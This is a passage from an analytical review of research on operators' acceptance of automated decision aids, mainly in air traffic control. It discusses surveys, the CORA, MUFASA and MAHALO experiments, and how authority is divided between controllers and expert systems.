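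These answers support the theory that people resist losing the valued part of a job, because the interviewers asked what controllers enjoyed before asking what they wanted from automation. But only six answers specifically named conflicts, though "radar work" presumably includes them, and only two of the 24 complaints were about monotonous and repetitive tasks. The Swedish research also supports the theory. Several controllers there asked for a tool to issue inbound clearances, a routine instruction for every arriving aircraft, so that they could concentrate on harder problems.

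Controllers' dislike of empty airspace may matter more than their dislike of dull tasks, because a controller supervising a computer that handles traffic well would have little to do even when the sector is full. In Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), Rieth, a researcher whose team had interviewed and surveyed controllers, says they already notice a shift from actively controlling traffic to passively controlling a system. Not everyone minds this shift. One Swedish respondent refused to become a monitor of the system, but another wrote "Just let me monitor".

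When Bekier and colleagues asked about controllers' existing tools, the complaints were mostly practical. The researchers sorted the answers into user-friendliness, functionality (whether the tool suits its purpose) and quality (including accuracy and false alarms).

| Question | Answers | User-friendliness | Functionality | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best features of present tools | 43 | 37.2% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
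| Worst features of present tools | 31 | 45.1% | 35.5% | 19.4% |
| Features to insist on in a new tool | 51 | 52.9% | 21.5% | 25.5% |

Some disuse may therefore be unrelated to authority, since a controller may avoid a tool because it is awkward to operate. But the questions were about the "features" of tools, and in the last case "design features", which encourages remarks about screens and menus. A controller who objected to machines making decisions at all had no obvious place to say so.

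The final question was whether automation could already perform the job's core tasks better than people, and all 20 controllers said no. Bekier and colleagues warn that the question was leading. The controllers had earlier named their most important task, usually keeping aircraft safely apart, and the interviewer then asked whether a machine could do it better than they could. The question was also about the technology of the day. A neutral engineer might have given the same answer in 2011, so the unanimous reply is poor evidence of prejudice.

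### The reasons controllers give

Operators may object to automating decisions in particular because they want to keep their authority or because they think automated decisions would be less safe. Svensson and Peukert also asked the 113 Swedish controllers in the survey directly about safety. On average, the controllers expected automation to increase and safety and their awareness of the traffic to fall. They also expected a higher workload, although reducing workload is a common reason for automating.

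In Svensson and Peukert's nine workshops, 35 controllers gave reasons for these expectations. Some said that frequent false alerts numbed them to warnings. Controllers often double-checked the system's information, which added to their work. One participant said of the present equipment, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work". The controllers did not want to become the automation's backup, and they worried that if it failed they would suddenly have to take over more traffic than they could handle alone.

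Much the same concerns led the National Research Council's 1998 panel to advise against automating risky decisions beyond level 4. This suggests that many controllers set their limits on automation for reasons an outside expert would recognise. But safety is the most respectable reason a controller can give, so one who mainly feared losing status or an interesting job might also cite it, perhaps sincerely.

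Controllers also learn some of their caution from their employers. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. They report that controllers are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. A controller who has followed that rule for twenty years may be repeating good practice when they tell a researcher that the computer should not decide, and their answer might not change unless the rule changes first.

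### Prejudice and experience

Two of the later results make it harder to believe that controllers resist out of pride in their craft and wariness of anything new, and that they will accept the equipment once they have used it.

In the third study of his thesis, Bekier presented various levels of automation to people who were not controllers. Their tipping point was at the same level as the controllers'. The non-controllers had no licence, professional status or skill to protect, so the threshold cannot depend entirely on belonging to the profession. Perhaps most people are uneasy about a machine making decisions of this kind, or think that whoever is accountable for a decision should make it.

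The two very different groups may have chosen the same threshold because of how the scale is worded. One step on a scale of automation stands out because the description changes there from a person deciding to a computer deciding, and respondents with no strong views may choose it for that reason alone. The two groups could also have different reasons for stopping at the same step. The comparison therefore weakens the professional pride explanation but does not rule it out.

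In the same study, user-friendliness, functionality and quality did little to predict acceptance among the non-controllers, which undermines the practical explanation from the interviews. People's complaints about the tools they use every day may not determine how much authority they would give a new one.

Experience with automation does not necessarily reduce resistance to it. *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2017) found that participants were less willing to accept higher levels of automation after working with automated assistance than before. The forty participants trained on a computer-based air traffic control programme, then did two exercises, one with the assistance and one without. The experimenters varied which exercise came first so that they could separate the effect of the assistance from the effect of practice.

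The result shows that familiarity can make people less willing to accept an aid, but one short exposure to one aid cannot establish that experience generally has this effect. The participants needed training on the programme, so they were probably not seasoned controllers, and a better or worse aid might have affected them differently. People who use an aid learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths, and may also find that they enjoy doing the work themselves. The controllers who came to accept automatic handoffs had a different experience, because the machine visibly reduced their workload.

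Length of service is also a poor guide to how operators answer. Svensson and Rönnberg found no statistically significant differences between less and more experienced Swedish controllers on any of the 14 statements, but most of their respondents were 40 or older, so the survey had few young controllers to compare with. A controller with many years in the job may also have spent very little time with a particular kind of automation.

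### Pilots choosing between consent and exception

Airline pilots' preferences are a useful comparison because pilots have long worked with automation that can act by itself. Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation management strategies*, surveyed 206 pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. These arrangements include the middle of the scale, which the Swedish statements did not cover.

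The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they cited most often was control. This supports the authority explanation more directly than anything in the controller surveys, because the pilots chose an arrangement and then said why. But by "control" they may have meant having the final say for its own sake, or being able to stop the machine from doing something unexpected. In the survey, 78.2 per cent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some time. Finding out whether surprises produce the preference for consent would require comparing those pilots with the minority who had never been surprised.

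Pilots' preference also shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high and when the task was not critical. They seem to have been weighing the effort of approving each action against the harm a mistake could do, rather than defending their authority on principle.

The problem with this compromise is that the pilots were most open to a power of veto when they would be least able to use it. This may be sensible for a minor task, but when a task is both urgent and critical, such as avoiding another aircraft, the two considerations conflict. What the pilot would want in that case cannot be inferred from a general preference for one arrangement.

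### Ships' officers and software developers

More recent surveys ask about AI assistants. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, recruited mariners and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey between December 2025 and April 2026, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two encounters with other ships, one simple and one crowded, and said what they would do. They then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and a display of how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The researchers had prepared this output in advance and made sure it was correct, so the survey did not involve a working assistant.

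The mariners were cautious but not hostile. On a five-point scale, they typically disagreed with statements that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, and were neutral about statements that it deserved trust. These ratings hardly changed between the simple encounter and the crowded one, and neither age nor time at sea made a statistically significant difference. In their comments, they welcomed help with understanding the traffic and building young officers' confidence. They worried about faulty sensors, interference with satellite positioning, and junior officers who would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves.

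Participants also tended to disagree that they had changed their intentions after seeing the assistant. Their own answers had mostly agreed with the expected solutions, so they seldom had reason to change, and their responses do not establish resistance. Testing for resistance would require cases in which the mariner and a correct assistant disagree. The survey also did not ask how much authority the assistant should have. Its results are evidence of openness to advice, but participants might still resist an assistant further up the scale, and the survey cannot show at what point. Most people who opened the survey did not finish it, so the answers may come disproportionately from those interested in the subject.

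Software developers set a similar limit on automation to control-room operators, although they usually have time to inspect a machine's work before it takes effect. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI. Three language models sorted 1,535 responses into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74 per cent of responses, the developer would let AI do no more than produce work for a person to approve. In another 10 per cent, the developer would let AI proceed unless a person vetoed it, and in 16 per cent the developer accepted full automation.

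Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, even subject to their approval. Those who identified more with a task were less likely to let AI decide without approval, while those who found a task more demanding were more likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that responsibility and the wish to keep valued work could each cause resistance, at different points on the scale. Woods had expected the burden of responsibility to cause trouble even where a machine only recommends. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, the reverse of what happened after the air traffic exercises. Their experience may not have caused this, since people who like AI presumably use it more.

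### From stated willingness to behaviour

In all these surveys, acceptance means willingness to use a system. Only experiments or records of use can show how much of the system's advice operators take. A controller who tells a researcher that a computer should never act without approval may, when busy, let several proposals go ahead because there is no time to object.

The Swedish respondents were not separating aircraft when they answered the questionnaire, and they could go back and change their answers, which no controller can do with an instruction that a pilot has already followed. They also had to imagine the automation, and different people will have imagined different systems. Svensson and Rönnberg acknowledge that their questionnaire did not say whether taking or delegating "control" meant all of it or only some. Many respondents wrote "Don't know" when asked what kind of automation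 they would like. An operator who rejects an imagined tool may be guessing that it will work badly. If so, a good tool could change the answer without changing the operator's attitude to authority.

Operators may also adjust their answers to what they think their employer will do next. The Swedish survey reached controllers through their managers, and a controller who fears that a provider will use automation to cut staff has a reason to understate how much automation they would accept. At Microsoft, the pressure was probably to favor AI, and Choudhuri and colleagues argue that the company's enthusiasm for it makes the remaining refusals more telling.

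Such distortions affect comparisons less than they affect absolute figures. If all respondents understate their willingness by about the same amount, the drop between a tool that advises and a tool that decides will still appear. This threshold therefore deserves more weight than any single percentage of people for or against automation. It is good evidence of how operators think decisions should be divided between people and computers, and so of what they are likely to object to when an employer proposes a new system, but weaker evidence of what they will do once the system is running.

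A rating also cannot easily capture how controllers use the tools they already have. Procter and Rouncefield found that the UK controllers needed conflict detection to manage present levels of traffic but did not let it direct their work. They had learned from experience and from colleagues in which unusual cases to doubt it, and in those cases they compared it with their other tools before deciding. If asked whether they trusted the tool, such controllers could truthfully answer yes or no, depending on which aircraft they had in mind.

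## Experiments on what the computer advises

A controller who rejects a computer's advice may object to taking advice from a computer, or may have had a different solution in mind. Questionnaires cannot separate these reasons well, because respondents are not responding to a specific piece of advice. Simulator experiments can, if the researchers control what the advice is and where it seems to come from. Acceptance here means following a specific piece of advice.

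### CORA's ranked solutions

In the early 2000s EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, was developing the Conflict Resolution Assistant, or CORA. It calculated several solutions to a predicted conflict and ranked them on a quality index (Flynn and Kauppinen, *CORA*, 2003). Ten controllers tried three versions in the laboratory in November 2002. They averaged 18.7 years of experience, and six were still working as controllers.

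EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant* (2003) describes the versions. In the user-driven version, the computer calculated solutions only when the controller asked. In the collaborative version, it calculated them in advance, signalled that they were ready and showed them on request. In both, the controller saw five solutions and could use one or ignore them all. In the automatic version, which used management by exception, the computer displayed only the best-ranked solution and carried it out when the time came unless the controller rejected it.

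After the day's exercises, seven controllers preferred the collaborative version, three preferred the user-driven one and nobody chose the automatic one. This agrees with the surveys, in which controllers wanted automation to suggest rather than decide. But the same ten people had also rated how well they and the computer cooperated after each exercise, and those ratings did not differ detectably between the versions. EUROCONTROL offered several explanations: the controllers mostly watched instead of working, they may not have been able to tell the versions apart, and their stated preferences may have been political. If they were political, a controller could have worked well with the automatic version and still not wanted to endorse it on record.

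Timing had a clearer effect than authority. The cooperation ratings differed significantly depending on whether the tool worked 5, 10 or 15 minutes ahead of the conflict. The controllers preferred 10 or 15 minutes, when they were still planning. Advice given at that stage is less likely to contradict a solution the controller has already chosen, because the controller may not yet have settled on one.

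CORA's designers wanted its solutions to resemble the ones controllers themselves use. Carl Westin's doctoral thesis, the fullest account of this line of research, lists the arguments Kirwan and Flynn considered for and against doing so. The arguments for it were that controllers would quickly see why the computer had suggested a familiar solution and would notice more easily if it malfunctioned. The arguments against it were that experts have trouble explaining their own expertise, that a computer that copied them would also copy their mistakes, and that controllers might disagree too much to give the tool a common approach to copy.

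### Matching one person's style

In his thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), Westin treated disagreement among controllers as a reason to match the decision aid to each controller. Strategic conformance is how closely the aid's solution and apparent reasoning match those of the person using it. The reasoning is "apparent" because the controller sees only the solution and has to guess how the computer reached it. The computer may reach the controller's preferred solution by a method the controller would never use.

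Controllers can resolve the same conflict in different ways. Suppose two similar aircraft, A and B, are approaching the same point at right angles and at the same speed, and the controller can only change their headings. The controller can turn either aircraft to pass behind the other. Many controllers prefer this because the conflict then needs little further monitoring. Others turn both aircraft slightly, which shares the detour between them. Sending B in front of A also works, but it adds distance and needs more monitoring. The international right-of-way rules favour one of these solutions, since the aircraft with the other on its right should give way, but controllers often choose without regard to them.

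An algorithm that minimises extra distance or fuel will always pick the same one of these solutions, whichever the controller prefers. Westin expected a match between the advice and the controller's preference to matter most when a tool is new. Operators come to trust a tool by using it, but may be unwilling to use one they don't yet trust. Advice that matches their own preference could persuade them to start.

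### The MUFASA experiment

CORA and similar projects could not guarantee that the computer's solution would match a particular controller's. In a project called MUFASA, Brian Hilburn, Westin and Clark Borst solved this problem by recording controllers' own solutions and playing them back as the computer's advice, instead of using a conflict-solving algorithm.

Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were working en-route controllers, three were near the end of their training and one worked in a tower. They averaged only 2.5 years of experience. In the first week, they solved conflicts by hand in short traffic scenarios, each containing one planned conflict. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so the controllers could change only headings and speeds. They used an experimental display that marked the safe and unsafe options. The researchers rotated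 each of four basic scenarios to make four versions and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left, so that controllers would meet the same conflict four times without realising it.

Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned these recordings into advisories. For each controller, half the advisories repeated that controller's own solution to the same conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, by moving another aircraft, changing speed instead of heading, or turning the other way. Both kinds kept the aircraft safely apart.

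In the fourth week, the controllers returned and worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated aid. An advisory appeared on the display with a beep, and they had fifteen seconds to accept or reject it. If they rejected it, they could solve the conflict their own way. The researchers told them that the advice would always work but would not always be the best available, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. None of the controllers reported recognising their own work.

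| Advisories | Accepted |
|---|---|
| All | 65.8% |
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% |
| In complex traffic | 74.6% |
| In simple traffic | 57.0% |

Whose solution it was and how complex the traffic was both made a statistically significant difference. Controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster, in an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9 for other solutions.

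The published counts differ. Westin's main description of the experiment mentions sixteen aided scenarios per controller, which would make only 256 advisories. Elsewhere in the thesis he explains that there were two simulations of sixteen scenarios, so each controller received 32 advisories, for a total of 512, or 256 of each kind. The thesis chapter, based on the team's 2014 journal paper, reports that controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61. The figure of 64 fits the other results, because accepting 192 of their own solutions and 145 of their colleagues' gives the reported total of 337, whereas with 61 rejections the total would be 340. The rejection rate is about a quarter either way.

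Controllers rejected the two kinds of advisory at different rates, although they believed both came from automation and only the content differed. A dislike of machine advice therefore cannot by itself explain the rejections. Controllers also accepted more than half of the solutions that they would not have chosen themselves, which is further evidence against the strong claim that operators reject any decision aid. They may still have had a milder prejudice against automation, but the experiment could not test for this because it had no human adviser for comparison.

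### Personal style or a better solution

The 18-point gap looks like a preference for one's own style, but it could also arise if common solutions are better than unusual ones. The researchers needed to show every controller a colleague's different solution, so if most controllers solved a given conflict the same way, that majority would have seen an unusual one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of 16 controllers solve a conflict in the common way and 4 in an unusual way. Nobody cares whose solution it is, and everyone accepts the common solution 80 per cent of the time and the unusual one 50 per cent of the time because the common one is better.

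| | Common solution | Unusual solution | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Own" advisories go to | 12 controllers | 4 controllers | 72.5% |
| "Colleague's" advisories go to | 4 controllers | 12 controllers | 57.5% |

These results would look a lot like MUFASA's, even though no controller in the example has a personal preference. The actual experiment was open to this problem. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of all four conflicts favoured some solutions over others, and his later analysis found that when a conflict was lopsided in this way, most controllers agreed on the overall geometry of a solution. The researchers also did not pair controllers so that each solution served equally often as someone's own and as someone else's. To separate style from quality, an analyst would need to compare controllers' responses to the same solution when it was their own and when it was not.

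The effect of traffic complexity is also hard to interpret. Westin suggests that controllers who were short of time accepted advice without fully evaluating it. The agreement ratings fit this explanation, since they differed less between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues' when traffic was complex, although this change was not statistically significant. But the gap in acceptance between the two kinds of solution was slightly larger in complex traffic, and hurried acceptance should have made it smaller. The busy scenarios also contained different conflicts from the quiet ones, so their advisories may have been easier to agree with.

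If controllers accepted more advisories in complex traffic because they were rushed, the higher acceptance does not show that they trusted the tool more. Accepting advisories without checking them did no harm in MUFASA because every advisory was safe, but it would be dangerous with a tool that is sometimes wrong.

### Consent and exception in fifteen seconds

MUFASA also varied what happened when the controller did not respond to an advisory. Under management by consent, the advisory lapsed after fifteen seconds, and under management by exception, the computer carried it out. The researchers detected no difference between these arrangements and combined the results before running their statistical tests.

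Westin thought their design made this contrast weak. The controller saw the same advisory and the same two buttons under both arrangements. The rule mattered only when the fifteen seconds ran out, which seldom happened because controllers usually answered in five or six. Since they were effectively working under the same arrangement throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether controllers mind losing authority. Other researchers have tested this in studies designed to vary authority.

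### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers were most struck by the quarter of cases in which controllers rejected their own solutions from a few weeks earlier. They suggested that the controllers might distrust automation, resist advice from anyone, misunderstand the advisory, or solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated these possibilities with fourteen Swedish participants, again replaying recorded solutions. This time they used a right-angle crossing as the designed conflict because it has no obvious best solution.

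The study of the advice's source involved five experienced controllers. The researchers told them before one session that another controller had made all the advisories, and before the other that automation had. Each advisory's window also named the source. This comes close to the fair test of bias described earlier. In questionnaires, the controllers favoured the human adviser, but their behaviour in the simulator showed no such preference. Westin attributes this partly to the controllers sometimes accepting advisories they disagreed with. An acceptance rate can therefore overstate how much operators like the advice, and a questionnaire can exaggerate their resistance to it in practice.

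Five people are too few to rule out a bias. The simplest statistical test uses only the direction of each person's preference. Even if all five controllers had accepted more advice from the human than from the machine, the result would have missed the usual 5 per cent threshold, because chance alone would make all five lean the same way about 6 per cent of the time. The team also lost part of one controller's data, and with four people the figure rises to 12.5 per cent. Tests that also use the size of each preference can be more sensitive, but they would still miss a modest bias in a group this small.

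Nine trainees who had finished basic training and were just starting on the job took part in the transparency study. They used either the display from the original experiment or a version that showed more clearly how the conflicting aircraft were related. They understood this version better, but it did not noticeably change which advice they accepted. They accepted 77.8 per cent of their own solutions and 66.7 per cent of other people's, according to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025). *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

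That difference is one advisory in every nine. A single trainee who accepted all of their own solutions and none of anyone else's would produce it, even if the other eight made no distinction. The result is in the same direction as MUFASA's but adds little to it. It is also unclear how many of the "own" solutions still matched what the trainees preferred. The researchers had recorded the trainees' own solutions on the plainer display, but trainees with the richer display solved more conflicts by changing speed, or speed and heading together, so a person's preferred solution may depend on how the screen presents the problem.

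The study of consistency used all fourteen people and offers the best explanation of the rejections. Each had solved the right-angle conflict four times by hand. The researchers looked for four kinds of pattern in these solutions. Ten people followed at least one pattern every time, and the other four did so three times. Some apparent consistency is to be expected when there are several patterns to match, and there was much less at a finer level, where only three people always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin's later analysis, which included the MUFASA data, found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not about the direction or exact size of a turn.

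A MUFASA advisory reproduced all these details exactly. A controller who always puts one aircraft behind the other but varies which one turns could easily reject a replay of last month's solution. Westin had expected controllers to reject a colleague's solution quickly, because it would look wrong at once, but they took 7.2 seconds on average to do so and only 6.0 seconds to reject one of their own. He suspects that some of the rejected replays no longer fit the controller's style, perhaps because the controller had since learned a better solution and remembered the old one as a mistake.

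These results can be explained without a dislike of computers, although the follow-ups cannot rule one out. To find out how much of the 25 per cent is inconsistency, researchers could ask controllers to solve each conflict by hand again in the same week that they judge the replays. If the controllers departed from their old solutions about a quarter of the time without any advice, inconsistency alone could explain the 25 per cent, with no need to assume prejudice against computers.

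### Learning each controller's style

Replaying recordings works only for conflicts that the controller has already solved. A useful tool would have to predict what the controller would do in a new situation, and the MAHALO project aimed to build one with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report the project's results with working controllers in Italy and Sweden.

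Each controller began by solving 36 conflicts by hand, six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. A personal model was supposed to match the individual, and a group model learned from many controllers' solutions. An optimised model was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, regardless of controllers' preferences. The group and personal models were meant to use a neural network that took images of the conflict display as input and predicted which aircraft the controller would turn and by how much.

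Thirty-six conflicts were far too few to train a network on one person, so the researchers wrote the personal models themselves from regularities in what each controller had done. MAHALO therefore tested personalised advice, but it did not show that a machine could learn to give it from that amount of data. The group models had more data, with 720 recorded solutions from Italy and 1,296 when the Swedish ones were added.

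Those totals also help explain why publications give different numbers of participating controllers. Westin and colleagues give 34, while Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 in their abstract and 36 in their text. At 36 conflicts each, 1,296 solutions would come from 36 people, 20 in Italy and 16 in Sweden. Probably 36 controllers did the manual exercise and 34 returned for the main experiment. Data errors then removed two more, leaving 18 Italians and 14 Swedes in the analysis. Neither publication states this sequence, and it doesn't explain the 35.

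In the main experiment, four to six weeks later, each controller supervised a simulated agent that ran the routine traffic and proposed a heading change whenever it found a conflict. The aircraft's tracks met at 68 degrees in one of the two conflicts and at 134 degrees in the other. Every controller met each conflict nine times, once for every combination of the three models and three amounts of explanation. The least informative version was a line showing the new heading. The next added a diagram of the safe and unsafe headings, and the fullest also stated in words how far apart the aircraft would pass. Controllers could accept the advice or alter it first, and the Swedish controllers, unlike the Italians, also had a button to reject it.

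| Conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the amount of explanation |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but at the 68-degree conflict in Italy controllers preferred the optimised advice, which took no account of them as individuals. They changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. At the same conflict in Sweden, controllers changed it by an average of 2.02 miles when the advice was optimised and 0.70 when it was personal.

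The Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. The personal models had apparently failed to capture what these controllers cared about, and the optimised one had matched it by accident. The optimised advice proposed a small turn early in the scenario, whereas the Swedish version waited longer and left a much wider margin. These similarity ratings reconcile the Italian result, which otherwise looks like evidence against matching, with the idea of strategic conformance. They may be unreliable, though, because controllers gave them at the same time as their agreement ratings, and people who like a solution may convince themselves that they would have thought of it.

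Westin and colleagues looked for a better measure and chose separation distance. They divided the controllers by whether the distance they usually kept was close to the one the optimised advice aimed for or further from it. The closer group mostly responded more favourably. Seven measures, three amounts of explanation and two conflicts in each of the two countries make 84 comparisons. Eleven were statistically significant, where chance alone would give about four, and one of the eleven favoured the group that was further away. A tool could plausibly adjust to a controller's usual separation distance, but the researchers chose this measure after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

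More explanation did not generally increase acceptance, and if anything acceptance tended to fall. A controller who can read off the planned separation can also see at once when it isn't the one they would have chosen. Westin and colleagues concluded that designers should not judge an explanation by how much agreement it produces, because its purpose is to help the controller decide whether the advice suits the situation. Cocchioni and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. That conclusion is more troubling, because a controller needs some way of knowing when the system is right.

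### The case for and against personalised advice

The argument for personalised advice is strongest when a problem has no single right answer. If turning either aircraft is equally safe and costs about the same, the controller's preference is a good way to choose between them. Familiar advice takes less time to check, and the controller doesn't have to dispute it during a busy period. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that controllers who can alter advice will sometimes make an optimal solution slightly worse, but they think the flexibility is worth it.

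Where one answer is better than another, matching a tool's advice to the controller's own choices can win acceptance without improving the advice. Suppose a controller would choose a poor solution in 50 of every 1,000 conflicts. A tool that copies the controller perfectly will propose the same 50 poor solutions, and the controller will tend to accept them because they look right. Suppose a second tool also makes 50 poor proposals, but its errors are unrelated to the controller's. The tool and the controller would both be wrong in only two or three conflicts. In the other 47 or so that the controller would have handled badly, the tool would propose something better. The controller would also have to recognise and reject about 47 poor proposals, so the second tool's acceptance rate would probably be lower than the copy's. It could still be more useful, because its disagreements would alert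 the controller to possible mistakes.

MUFASA could not detect this kind of harm because its advisories were all safe. The researchers could measure how often controllers accepted advice, but not how often they should have accepted it. Westin warns that a personalised system can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise advise developers to check such systems against performance targets and not to make imitation their main goal.

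Teamwork creates another difficulty. Controllers often work in pairs, one handling the aircraft directly and the other planning ahead, and they frequently hand traffic over to each other. Their training encourages similar working styles so that each can anticipate what the other will do. A tool that reinforced each person's habits would work against that training, and it might leave a controller who takes over a position with a half-finished plan tailored to someone else.

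Personalized conflict resolution has so far mostly stayed in the laboratory. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* examined 16 papers published between 2015 and 2024 and found that most used artificial, isolated conflicts. In one, models trained on individual novices predicted their choices better than a model trained on the whole group, and worked best for the most consistent novices. But personal models need a lot of data. Another team recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios from two controllers to train a model for each, and those models could predict only heading changes. Several of the systems ignore altitude changes, which many controllers prefer.

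One of the reviewed studies offered controllers a solution in their own style, the most efficient solution, and a compromise between the two. The controllers liked their own style best, but the compromise was a close second and the most efficient solution was less popular. If this holds in larger groups, a tool could recover some efficiency while losing little acceptance. The right balance may also depend on experience. When researchers compared two controllers, the one with less radar experience sometimes adopted the other's solutions because they seemed more efficient, while the more experienced one accepted only solutions that looked identical to their own.

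The survey also suggests starting with closely matched advice and moving gradually towards more efficient solutions as controllers get used to the tool. This would address Westin's worry about tools that nobody trusts enough to try. But controllers would learn to trust the tool during months when it agreed with them and they had little reason to check its advice carefully, and the advice would then start to change. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system be able to explain why its solution is better when it departs from a controller's preferences. In MAHALO, however, the controllers whose preferences were furthest from the optimised advice tended to alter it more when they had more information about it.

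## Experiments on who makes the decision

The MUFASA researchers varied what the computer advised, while other experimenters have kept the computer much the same and varied who decides when it acts. If operators resist mainly to protect their authority, they should dislike losing it even when the new arrangement lightens their work and makes the result safer. To test this, experimenters have to measure preference, workload and performance separately.

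### Who assigns the conflicts

*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes experiments at the University of Valenciennes in France that tested two ways of dividing aircraft conflicts between a radar controller and an expert system called SAINTEX. SAINTEX could resolve only simple conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one of them and later putting it back on course.

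Under the explicit arrangement, the controller was initially responsible for every conflict but could hand a simple one to SAINTEX and take it back. Under the implicit arrangement, the computer estimated the controller's workload from the traffic. When the workload passed a set limit, the computer gave SAINTEX the simple conflict with the nearest deadline. The controller could see SAINTEX's planned action but could not take the conflict back.

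Nine qualified controllers worked an imaginary sector both without help and under each arrangement. The group designed the traffic to overload them, with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Controllers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. The group measured safety as near misses divided by conflicts, and economy by comparing the fuel aircraft burned with the theoretical minimum.

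Eight of the nine controllers rated the session without help as the most demanding. If the three sessions had been equally hard, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. Of those eight, four reported less work when the computer assigned the conflicts and four when they did it themselves. Performance was better with either kind of help than with none, and the implicit arrangement seemed the safest. But the controllers disliked it because they could not change the allocation when SAINTEX's solution was not the best.

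The controllers did not prefer the arrangement that gave the better performance, as the authority explanation predicts. However, the implicit arrangement both let the computer assign conflicts and made those assignments irreversible. The controllers complained about the irreversibility, and they might have had no objection to a computer that assigned conflicts but let them take any of them back. The reason they gave also concerned the quality of the solutions, so a better SAINTEX might have met with less resistance under the same rules.

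The performance result is less certain than the complaint. Lemoine and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference in safety, and they do not mention varying the order of the sessions. If every controller worked first without help, then under the explicit arrangement, then under the implicit one, practice could account for part of the improvement. The explicit arrangement also had a disadvantage unrelated to authority, because controllers had to predict their own workload and decide what to hand over, in addition to controlling the traffic, when they were busiest.

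### Giving the choice to a colleague

In its next experiment, the group let someone else take on this extra work. French sectors have two controllers: a radar controller, who talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts, and a planning controller, who coordinates with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable. Three pairs of qualified controllers took part at France's eastern en-route centre, handling about 60 aircraft an hour in traffic the researchers had assembled from real flights.

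Each pair of controllers worked both without help and under two new arrangements. In one, either controller could give a simple conflict to SAINTEX, though the planning controller usually did so. In the other, a scheduling program assigned these conflicts based on its forecast of the radar controller's workload, and only the planning controller could overrule it.

All the radar controllers said they preferred the planning controller to assign the conflicts, because the planning controller had more information, had it earlier and perhaps had more time. They usually kept those assignments. SAINTEX handled about a third of the sector's traffic, but the radar controllers kept checking what it did. They had some reason to, because SAINTEX took over single conflicts rather than whole flights, so an aircraft it was steering could come into conflict with one the controller was steering.

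These controllers willingly gave up one decision, who handles a conflict, to a colleague they trusted. This counts against the idea that operators guard all their authority. It is weaker evidence about machines, since a person could always correct the program. The preference also comes from only three pairs, and there was no comparison session in which the radar controller alone assigned conflicts.

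The planning controllers were less satisfied. They wanted to change the timing of SAINTEX's instructions or the way it solved a conflict, but the system only let them accept or reject its solution. Controllers also thought SAINTEX would be useless at the traffic levels of the time, because there were so few conflicts that handing any over would leave them underworked. The system also did not take into account weather, military zones or the behaviour of pilots.

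In recordings of controllers talking under the same three conditions, pairs with more help planned further ahead and worked together more easily. But the more responsible they felt for assigning tasks, the more they criticised the machine. This may be because someone who has to decide whether to use SAINTEX must look closely at its solutions, and so finds more faults in them than someone who leaves the decision to a program. If so, giving operators more authority could lead to more complaints about the equipment, which a manager might mistake for resistance.

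### Help that arrives uninvited

A system can also decide to step in when the operator appears to be making mistakes. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) built one at Delft University of Technology that detected "self-complicating" decisions, which solve one conflict but create others. It calculated four alternatives to each of the participant's turns and counted a turn as self-complicating if it created more new conflicts than the best alternative.

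After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, the system issued advisories for 30 seconds. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. If they did neither, the system carried it out. In effect, the system switched itself to management by exception when it classed the participant's decisions as poor. In a fourth condition, participants got warnings of imminent conflicts but no advisories.

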